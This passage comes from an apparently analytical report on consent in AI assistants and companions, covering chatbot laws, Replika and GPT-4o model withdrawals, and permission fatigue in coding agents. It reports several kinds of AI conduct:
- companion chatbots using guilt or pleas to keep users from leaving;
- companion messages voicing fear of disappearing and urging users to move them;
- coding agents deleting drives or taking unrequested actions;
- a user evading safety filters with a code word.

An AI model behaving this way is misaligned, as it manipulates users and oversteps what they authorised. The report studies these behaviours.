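Becoming a confidant does not meet this test, because many people would lose a lot if assistants were forbidden to listen. A client who cannot date their therapist can date other people, but someone who loses the only listener they can afford may have nobody else to talk to.

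Using what a user has confided to sell things to her is a much better candidate for a change that consent cannot permit. Suppose that in May the company asked Dana to let the assistant use her moods to decide when to recommend paid services. She might well agree because by then she trusts the assistant, and the company would be exploiting that trust. The change could lead her to spend money when she was least able to judge, and she would lose almost nothing if the company were unable to ask. The ban on referral commissions protects counselling clients from a similar conflict of interest. The same goes for an assistant that uses her attachment to talk her out of leaving, or tells her to keep their conversations secret from people who could help.

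Romance is harder to classify. An assistant that supports someone through a breakdown and then becomes their lover combines two roles that counsellors must keep apart. But the assistant has no desires to satisfy, and an adult may want the romance and benefit from it. It seems reasonable to forbid assistants to steer distressed users towards romance, while leaving adults free to ask for it. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a warm reply can look like an invitation, and providers choose how warm their assistants are.

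### Laws about AI therapy

Some US states have started to prohibit some options, while others only require notices. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count at least eight states with laws specifically about mental-health chatbots. Nevada, Utah and Illinois were the first, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. These laws, and several of the states' wider laws on companion chatbots, restrict a chatbot's claims to be a mental-health professional or to provide professional care. Colorado's companion chatbot law extends such limits to other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers.

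Some of the laws that people sometimes call bans on AI therapy only forbid a chatbot to claim that it is a therapist, while others forbid the service itself. Under the first kind, a chatbot can still listen to Dana at midnight, and the rule protects her consent because she cannot agree to something that has been falsely described to her. The second kind takes the decision away from her, so it matters whether she has anywhere else to go.

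Connecticut's companion law goes further for children. It bars companies from offering a minor a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. Because the ban depends on what the product can do, a disclaimer would not get around it. The law takes effect in 2027.

### New York's law on companion features

New York has the most detailed law on how a chatbot may relate to a child. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors.

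| What the feature concerns | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Its nature | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Its role | Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
| Its manner | Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; ask about or comment on emotions unprompted |
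| Its memory | Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before |
| Direct harm | Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement above its safety guardrails; produce sexually explicit material |

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, including general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics. A chatbot that can discuss only phone bills, for example, is unlikely to become a user's confidant.

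A teenager cannot waive these protections. The ban on personal opinions applies even if the user asks for one, and the text has no exception for parental permission. Any contract waiving liability is void. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

This law still allows adults to have all of these features once the company has checked their age by an approved method. New York's rule is closer to an age of consent than to the counsellors' ban on sex with clients, which applies to adults because of the relationship they are in. It does not protect someone like Dana, whose agreement might be unreliable because of months of attachment rather than her age.

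The law's critics doubt that companies will know how to comply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, notes that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over safety. The final text drops that condition, so even telling a student that she has asked a smart question might break the law. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State wanted the state to let its existing law on companion chatbots work first. That law, in force since November 2025, relies partly on notices to users.

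The restriction on memory is the most direct attempt to stop drift. If a 16-year-old mentions a break-up while revising chemistry, the assistant will not ask about it the next day, and she will have to explain it again if she wants to return to it. It is uncertain whether this will make teenagers less attached. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier chats made little difference to attachment. The participants were adults, but the result suggests that a teenager could still come to rely on an assistant that keeps no memory from one day to the next.

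The same restriction could make it harder for an assistant to help. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate their response when a user repeatedly shows signs of crisis. Taken literally, New York's text would prevent an assistant from using what a teenager said about suicide on Monday to recognise on Wednesday that she was still in danger. It might also prevent the assistant from pointing out that she had begun to confide in it every evening, because that would require using personal information from earlier sessions and probably raising her feelings unprompted. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and those rules could allow the assistant to do both.

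## Changes the provider makes, and who can be asked to agree

Suppose that in July Dana asks her assistant never to use their nighttime conversations when it writes to recruiters. It agrees and saves a note. In August the provider replaces the model, and the new one interprets the note more loosely. Or the provider cuts the memory each user gets, and the note disappears. In both cases, the assistant had no power to keep the agreement because the provider controls the model and its memory.

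An assistant can state terms and follow them, but it does not control its own model, memory or rules. If it promises that these will stay the same, it is like a shop assistant promising that the shop will never raise its prices. A court might hold a company to something its chatbot said, but the chatbot cannot make the company comply. Of the three ways that scope changes, this lack of control matters most for a provider's update, because the company alone decides on the update, while the user's whole history is with the assistant.

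### Who controls the relationship

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Lange (2026) argues in six steps that this arrangement is a moral problem no matter how well the assistant behaves.

1. Companies design AI companions so that users expect what they would expect from a friend or partner: commitment, safety in confiding, and a chance to put things right after a betrayal.
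2. Those expectations presuppose three conditions. What each party contributes must be its own (independence). No outsider may decide how either party behaves (non-control). No outsider may replace either party while the relationship seems to carry on (non-substitutability).
3. The provider decides how the AI responds, can change that at will, and can swap the model. All three conditions therefore fail.
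4. The provider does this from outside the conversation, where the user cannot hold it to account.
5. Anyone who deliberately leads people to rely on something takes on duties about that reliance, and it is a further wrong to create expectations that the arrangement cannot meet.
6. So there is a serious moral reason against designing such products, although other reasons could outweigh it.

The three conditions are less demanding than they sound. A friend's upbringing did much to shape her character, but what she says to you is still hers, so she is independent in Lange's sense. A café manager sets a barista's hours and menu but does not control how she chats with a regular customer. When your doctor retires, you know you are starting again with someone new. With an AI companion, however, the provider can switch to a new model overnight and keep the chat history, and the relationship appears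 to continue.

Lange calls the provider's position "unilateral relationship revision power". Its effects are clearest after something goes wrong. If a friend repeats your secret, you can confront her and she can apologise. A user whose AI companion turns cold after an update can complain to the companion, but the company made the change. The company can restore the old version, but that is another product decision, and it still leaves the user with nobody in the relationship to forgive.

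### Nannies, financial advisers and users who know

Earp and colleagues compare relationships with AI to a child's relationship with a nanny, where the parents set the terms. Lange replies that parents control the nanny's job but not her character. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire somebody else. This is a real difference from an AI companion, whose character the provider can change. Still, a child can be as upset by losing a nanny as a user is by an update, and parents don't need the child's consent to dismiss her. They do owe the child an explanation and some care over the parting, which suggests that the provider's duties may concern how it makes a change more than whether it makes one.

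The case of the financial adviser supports the fifth step. An adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust and hearing about her fears and her family cannot then say that she chose to rely on the advice and that nobody promised anything. If the adviser was following scripts the firm wrote to build intimacy, the firm has duties too, because it deliberately encouraged her reliance and profits from it.

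The same example shows why terms of service do not settle the matter. An adviser's contract might include the clause "no fiduciary relationship is intended", but the clause does not cancel duties the adviser's conduct has created. For Lange, terms of service inform a customer about a product, but her expectations arise in the conversation, where the companion remembers her troubles and asks how she is.

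The fifth step's claim of a further wrong is harder to accept. Lange thinks the firm still does something objectionable even if it gives notice and compensates its clients fairly, because it encourages them to rely personally on an adviser it can reassign. But many clients would not feel wronged by a reassignment if the adviser had told them early on that it might happen.

One objection is that users know they are using a product. Lange answers that companies design companions so that this knowledge does not govern how people engage with them, and that the knowledge would not give users any way to hold the provider to account within the conversation. The second point is right, but the first shows only that the design causes people to expect continuity, not that they are entitled to it. People cry at films without thinking the actors owe them anything. If Dana knows that models change every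 few months, she has a weak claim to keep the present one. She has a stronger claim that the assistant should not tell her it will always be there, and that the company should warn her before a change.

Lange accepts that the argument is weaker for general-purpose assistants, because users like Dana created the closeness themselves. But a provider that can foresee such use and permits it must either design the assistant to disengage or accept the duties that follow. Many people would lose a listener they value if the assistant disengaged, so accepting the duties seems better.

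### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users in every country. People paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life for this feature. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Luka gave users no notice or choice, and they did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

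*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts per day rose from about 93 to 374, and the share that software classed as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of the total), and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Posts did not turn similarly negative in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

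The researchers also read 100 of the posts the software classed as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness, and 40 connected it to losing their Replika altogether. The grief was real, but not every post classed as sad was about grief. People who post on fan forums are also likely to be more attached than most users, and those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it.

### OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o

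GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a dated history of the model. OpenAI changed what GPT-4o users got at least four times in under a year, with varying amounts of notice and choice.

| Change | Notice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: an update makes GPT-4o flattering; OpenAI reverses it within days | Users found it changed overnight | None |
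| August 2025: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Little | None at first; within days, paying users could select GPT-4o again |
| September 2025: ChatGPT moves some sensitive conversations to another model | A general announcement on 2 September | None; it applied whichever model the user had picked |
| February 2026: OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth |

The August change caused the loudest protest. Lai (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One person who used the model in a creative business said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that removing the choice helped turn private grievances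 into a protest about rights. However, the data show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to appear together, and the posts come from a few hundred people who were already using a protest hashtag.

When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw GPT-4o for good, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. The percentage is a poor guide to how much the model mattered. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so if the figure covers all users, its denominator includes many who could not have chosen the model. Even 0.1% could also be a large number of people, since 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000.

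Users who moved to an alternative could also lose it. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had settled on it had to move again within four weeks. Some users might have kept using GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for software developers, where OpenAI had announced no changes "at this time". But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed from that interface the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, leaving one from November 2024.

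OpenAI could have given more notice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given about three months' notice for GPT-5, which it withdrew on the same day. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* tells businesses and universities that they can switch on some older models for a limited period while they adapt, so a company with a workflow built around a model can get a transition that somebody like Dana cannot.

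### How users try to keep a companion

Some users respond to an update by trying to restore what they had. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a partner. Several had started with job applications, work advice or creative writing, much as Dana did.

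These people steered their companions with standing instructions about how to behave, and with "anchor" phrases meant to bring back a familiar personality after an update. One used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering the safety rules. To preserve a companion, they kept long documents about its character and their history together, sometimes with the companion's help. If that failed, they copied the documents and instructions to another product, such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, or to a model running on their own computer.

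Moving a companion to another service worked only partly. One woman found that her companion said the same things on Grok but was "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted that the companion would still be the same, or that the relationship would feel as natural. The study probably overstates how persistent users are, because Lee and colleagues recruited largely from communities of people who had kept such relationships going. One survey respondent was pleased that, after the updates, a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

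Only running a model at home removes the provider's power, and Lange agrees that the argument would not apply to a companion whose model and settings the user controls. Few people will want to do this to keep an assistant that edits their CV, and those who don't can only switch to another provider.

Some companions' messages urged users to make the move and expressed a fear of disappearing. Whatever produced those messages, users were deciding whether to leave a product while its output pressed them to continue the relationship.

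### When the product asks for permission

A provider that wants to store more about Dana, or do more in her name, has to ask her, and the most convenient way is through the assistant. But the provider benefits if she agrees, and it also shapes how the assistant asks. "May I remember this so that I can be there for you?" is a request for data, but refusing it could feel like rejecting a friend.

No study here tested a request like that, but there is good evidence about a similar moment, when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 adults chat with a companion-style chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned one of six replies to each person, who could then leave by pressing a button and confirming, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

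| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a calm and peaceful day (control) | 16 | 0.2 |
| Said it existed only for the user and needed them | 42 | 0.9 |
| Protested that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Complained that it had not had an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Described grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Had "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 |

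All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the control. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. Promising one more thing kept people by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and about three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it. After the chatbot pleaded not to be left alone again, one participant assured it that it had been "more than enough".

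The experiment shows that one sentence from a chatbot can change what people do after they have announced a decision, even when they don't enjoy it. It does not show that chatbots trap people, because it told participants when to say goodbye and the largest effect was less than a minute and a half. Someone who feels obliged to console a chatbot before leaving may also find it awkward to refuse it access to her inbox.

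Companies can avoid such replies. De Freitas and colleagues also sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. Five answered manipulatively 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. In a later experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit the app, so companies have some commercial reason to stop. But companies see an extra minute of use in their figures immediately, while customers put off by the replies may take months to leave. It would be safer to put requests for permission in fixed wording outside the chat, and to stop the assistant from arguing with a refusal.

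### The provider's case for not asking

A company does not usually wrong people when it stops offering something, so it does not normally need their consent to withdraw a feature or a model. Similarly, a therapist may retire without her clients' permission, although she should give them time to find somebody else. This argument is a better defence of Luka and OpenAI than anything in their terms of service.

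Waiting for agreement can also be dangerous. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, it endorsed harmful ideas. If OpenAI had asked each user whether to reverse the update, those who most enjoyed the flattery might have kept it, including some it was harming. Their conversations with the model may have helped form that preference, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its retirement. That warning needs careful handling, because a company could use it to dismiss any complaint as a product of that rapport.

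Many changes that providers make are meant to protect people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or ended something that users had formed a relationship with. In 15 of them, the company acted for safety or to comply with laws or other outside rules. Sometimes the people at risk were children, and an adult user cannot accept a risk on their behalf.

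Urgency can justify making a change before asking users, but not leaving it unexplained or making it broader than necessary. Luka could have explained the removal on the day it happened. The Italian order concerned Italians' data and the risk to minors, but Luka took the feature away from adults everywhere. It gave the feature back to many of them seven weeks later, which suggests that it could have made a narrower change.

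Character.AI gave more warning, though it was under legal pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. It announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, and limited them to two hours a day before the ban. Some users were still very distressed, but the case shows that a company can give several weeks' warning of a serious safety change when the danger allows. In Do and colleagues' collection, all five restrictions on what users could discuss were for safety or compliance, and none came with adequate notice.

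### Notice, opt-outs, portability and review

Lange proposes that providers make up for the accountability missing from the conversation by accepting limits from outside it, such as notice periods, opt-out periods, data portability and independent review. These would give the user a few commitments from the provider, which can keep an agreement, although the assistant still could not.

Giving notice is the least a company can do. Twenty of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues studied came without adequate notice. For 19 of the changes, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with posts from the two weeks after. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. A lack of notice had no clear link with this immediate reaction, but signs of depression rose more in the days after changes made without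 it. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people that an AI interaction would end reduced their sense of loss, so notice probably helps somewhat. Its main value may be practical, since two weeks' notice would give Dana time to save what she wanted and take back her inbox.

People's reactions were more clearly linked to whether the company offered practical help, such as an export of conversations, temporary access to the old version or a refund. Companies offered no such help with 22 of the changes. In those cases loneliness rose more sharply in users' posts, with odds about 49% higher than where the company had offered help. The comparison rests on few cases, and companies that help their users may differ in other ways. The researchers also mostly chose changes that had provoked complaints, so these figures do not describe ordinary updates.

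An opt-out that lets users return to the old version gives them an actual choice. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the update made their companion cold, expected mourning was 51 out of 100 without an opt-out and 39 with one, so the option helped but left much of the loss in place. When the update changed nothing, the option raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Old models cost money to run and may be unsafe, so a provider cannot offer them for ever. A fixed opt-out period of a few months would suit changes of style, but users should not be able to return to a dangerous version.

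Portability lets users take their records when they leave. When the company behind the chatbot Pi turned to business products, it gave users tools to export their conversations. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that users identify a particular AI by how it looks or sounds, how it usually behaves and what they have shared with it. An export carries the shared history and perhaps some instructions about behaviour, so it preserves only part of what people recognise. Ru's theory is untested, though it fits what people said after moving their companions. Exporting also reduces privacy, because Dana would be giving months of confidences to a second company.

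Independent review best fits Lange's complaint because it makes the provider answer to somebody. Reviewers could check whether a change was broader than its reason required, whether users had enough time, and whether a request for permission was fair. Providers change their models too often for reviewers to examine every adjustment, so a workable rule would cover changes that remove a model, noticeably alter its manner, or put stored confidences to a new use. In an emergency, the provider could act first and justify the change within a few weeks. Reviewers would need the power to order a longer transition or a narrower change, because if they could only advise, the provider would still make the decision. Even with that power, they could not consent on Dana's behalf to a new use of her confidences.

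## Why people stop reading repeated consent requests

Suppose Dana's assistant has to ask her before it sends each email to a recruiter. In the first week she reads every draft. By the fourth week she has approved a hundred without finding a mistake, so she presses "Send" as soon as the button appears. Then a recruiter asks why she left her last job, and the assistant's draft includes something she said one night about her old manager. She approves it without reading it, and the company now has a record of her consent to every message.

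### Habituation, reading time and resignation

People often call this "consent fatigue", but the phrase covers at least three problems, which call for different measurements and different remedies.

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a signal as it repeats. Researchers can measure it by showing people the same kind of request many times, including an occasional one they should refuse. If people catch fewer of these over the session, their attention is probably falling. Researchers can also track eye movements or brain activity. Changing how the request looks helps distinguish habituation from tiredness, because someone who has only got used to a signal should notice a new one.

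People may skip even the first consent notice they receive because reading it takes time. A 2,400-word notice takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute, and someone who expects to agree anyway may prefer to spend that time on something else. Researchers can compare how long people spend on a notice with how long it takes to read, then shorten it and see whether more people finish.

Resignation means accepting something because refusing seems pointless. A resigned person may have read and understood the whole request, so a quiz on its contents may not detect resignation. Researchers have to ask people what they would prefer and compare their answers with what they chose. They can then test whether more people refuse when refusing is easy and makes a difference.

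A brighter warning might help someone who has stopped noticing warnings, but it won't help someone who thinks refusing is useless. A better notice improves only a person's understanding of the situation, but Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that effective human oversight of an AI agent also requires the power to intervene, the authority to act, and procedures for following up.

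### Experiments on dialogs, warnings and cookie banners

In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell varied the wording and buttons of a real consent dialog for users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often when the dialog looked like a software licence, and less often when it was polite or made clear that the choice was voluntary. These users presumably cared about privacy more than most, but they seem to have learned from other software to click through such boxes. So a user can bring this habit to a product that has never asked them for anything.

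Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain imaging, eye tracking and a field study to examine how people habituate to security warnings over time. Responses to an unchanging warning weakened with repetition and recovered only partly between days. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held people's attention better.

Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, are probably the consent requests Europeans see most often. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested them on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In three experiments, they varied the banner's position, the choices it offered and its wording. The choices ranged from none to a separate box for each company that would receive data. Some banners made the "Accept" button stand out or had the boxes already ticked.

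Placing a consent banner at the lower left, offering a simple yes or no, and highlighting or pre-selecting an answer all had relatively large effects on website visitors' decisions, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on Europe's data-protection law. If a highlighted button changes what people agree to, their answers partly reflect the banner's design and not only their views on tracking.

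In experiments by Utz and colleagues, visitors who responded to a website's consent banner typically did so within four to eight seconds. One banner had about 45 words in English translation, which would take around eleven seconds to read at 240 words a minute. About 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds. The researchers did not ask visitors to opt in to the study beforehand, partly because they expected most people to ignore the request. But the experiments compared designs and did not present the same person with many different requests, so they cannot show whether people were skipping banners out of habit or had no time for them.

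Many banners also gave people little reason to read them. Of the real banners that the researchers examined before the experiments, 86% offered only a confirmation button that had no effect, so clicking it without reading was sensible.

Other banners do offer a choice but make refusing harder. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) surveyed the designs of leading consent platforms and tested how they influence people. According to *Cookiescanner* (2023), the survey collected these platforms' banners from 10,000 popular websites. Another study examined banners on 300 news sites by hand and found manipulative designs on 297. People who have learned from such banners that refusing isn't worth the effort may not try very hard to refuse when an assistant asks for consent.

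### Europe's plan for fewer banners

The European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in November 2025, partly to "limit consent fatigue", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission wanted people to set their preferences once in the browser and websites to obey them. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed that idea from the position it agreed on 21 October 2026.

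KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the remaining proposals. Websites would not need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as counting their own visitors anonymously or measuring advertisements matched only to the page on display. For everything else, sites would have to let people refuse with a single click. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months, rather than the six months the Commission had proposed.

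None of this is law. Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and that the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments. KIberblick expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Member states would have 24 months after the law takes effect to put the cookie rules into national law, so some websites might not change until 2029 or later.

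The four-month wait may be the most useful part for assistants. Without it, a site can keep asking after each refusal until it gets a yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who does not want tracking presses "Accept" by mistake one time in ten. If a site asks every day for 30 days, its chance of getting at least one yes is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it has to wait four months after each refusal, it can ask three times in a year, and the chance is about 27%. A provider that kept asking Dana for permission to use her confidences could also get a yes by mistake, even if she never changed her mind.

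### AI agents that ask before they act

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer and often ask permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

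Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like habituation, although the people who had answered 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Most testers missed the command even early on, so repetition within the session cannot be the main explanation. They may already have had the habit before the session, failed to recognise the danger, or cared less because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

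For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and approving each request exhausting, and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

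Many users switch the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests bypassed. Choosing "don't ask again" turns a series of specific consents into one broad consent, often when the user is most annoyed. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

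Switching requests off can be harmful. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including agents that wiped whole drives and leaked passwords. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports. People seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong, so this is not a rate among users. In another 31 reports, some of which may overlap with the 80, the request gave the user too little information. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

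Anthropic published its figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. The check became the default for new sessions on several of its plans on 14 August 2026, and in October the company said it would extend the check to most Claude apps. Users get a notice in the product and can switch back. Here a provider widened an assistant's authority to act, and on this evidence the change may well make people safer.

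But an automated check cannot give consent for the user. It can block a command that would delete a database, because almost nobody wants that. An email telling a recruiter about Dana's quarrel with her manager is harmless by any technical standard, but Dana might still object to it.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people stop reading requests, they could instead decide once, while they are paying attention, what an assistant may do. Yan (2026) tested this form of precommitment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

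One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for people with the automated review. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points with individual approval and 14.5 points with automated review, but the second gap was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of the rule-writers also joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

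Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant then asked, they tended to agree.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
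| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Habituation does not explain this well. The rule-writers saw about 11 requests on average and the people who approved everything saw 18, yet the rule-writers approved unrequested actions more readily. Part of the difference could arise because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the request and so does not appear in the last column. The rule-writers may also have felt already protected by the rules, although Yan did not test this. The rule-writers reported feeling about as much in control as everyone else.

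Rules did work when people used them to commit themselves. "Never" rules stopped 31 of the rule-writers' 97 blocked actions without anyone having to pay attention. In Dana's case, "never use what I say at night in an email" would protect her even on a day when she was too tired to read, while "ask me first" would protect her only if she read the request.

### An illustrative model of declining readership

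A simple model shows how quickly attention could run out. The numbers are invented. Suppose 60% of people read the first notice, and each later notice keeps 80% of the previous one's readers. The share who read notice number *n* is then

0.6 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

48% of people read the second notice, about 25% read the fifth, and about 8% read the tenth. Adding up the shares for all the notices gives the number that an average person reads. Even if the notices never stop, the total is only 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or three. The average person reads about 2.7 of the first ten notices and about 0.3 of all the later ones combined.

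In this model, each trivial notice makes people less likely to read an important one that follows. If the important notice comes third, 38% of people read it. If it comes after 20 trivial ones, fewer than 1% do. If a company sent so few notices that people were as likely to read each one as the first, five notices would get as many readings in total as an endless series of frequent ones.

The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that people stopped fell from about 17% to 5% over roughly 50 requests, a decline of about 2.4% per request. If readership started at 60% and fell at the same rate with each notice, people would read about 25 notices on average before giving up. The comparison is loose, because catching a dangerous command differs from reading a notice, but it suggests that attention may last longer than the 80% figure implies.

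The model also leaves out any recovery of attention and any difference between notices. Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers between days. A user who has ignored nine notices about new features might still read a tenth about her medical records. The average can mislead too, since three readings per person could mean that everyone reads three notices, or that a few people read all of them and most read none.

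### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure, in which the law makes one party give another information before a decision, usually fails. People do not read most of what they receive, and those who do often lack the background to use it. Shortening a notice helps little when the decision is complicated. Each new notice seems like a small burden to the lawmakers who require it, but it leaves people with less attention for the others. Disclosure can also do harm, because legislators who have required a notice may feel they have dealt with the problem, and a company can point to the notice when something goes wrong.

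Much of the evidence here fits that argument. A longer permission request probably would not have helped testers who missed a clearly dangerous command. The argument also applies to reminders that a chatbot is not human, which some laws require companies to repeat.

Defenders of disclosure reply that timing and design matter. Emanuel and colleagues' trial of consent forms found that a shorter and clearer form improved understanding, though the participants were only imagining a decision. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts a task. They may reject plans mainly because plans are more often wrong, but they must be reading many of them. They can judge a plan, and changing it affects the work they are about to get.

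A notice can do some good even when few users read it. Journalists and regulators may read it on their behalf, and a company that has to announce a new use for what people have told it in confidence may decide not to go ahead. These are reasons to publish policy changes, but they do not turn a user's click into consent. A company that needs a user's permission cannot rely on someone else having read the notice.

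Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case is therefore strongest against routine notices that arrive when there is nothing to decide, and weaker against a short question asked just before an unusual action, when the answer changes what happens next. A provider could satisfy both sides by asking fewer questions, and only those whose answers it would act on.

### What brings attention back

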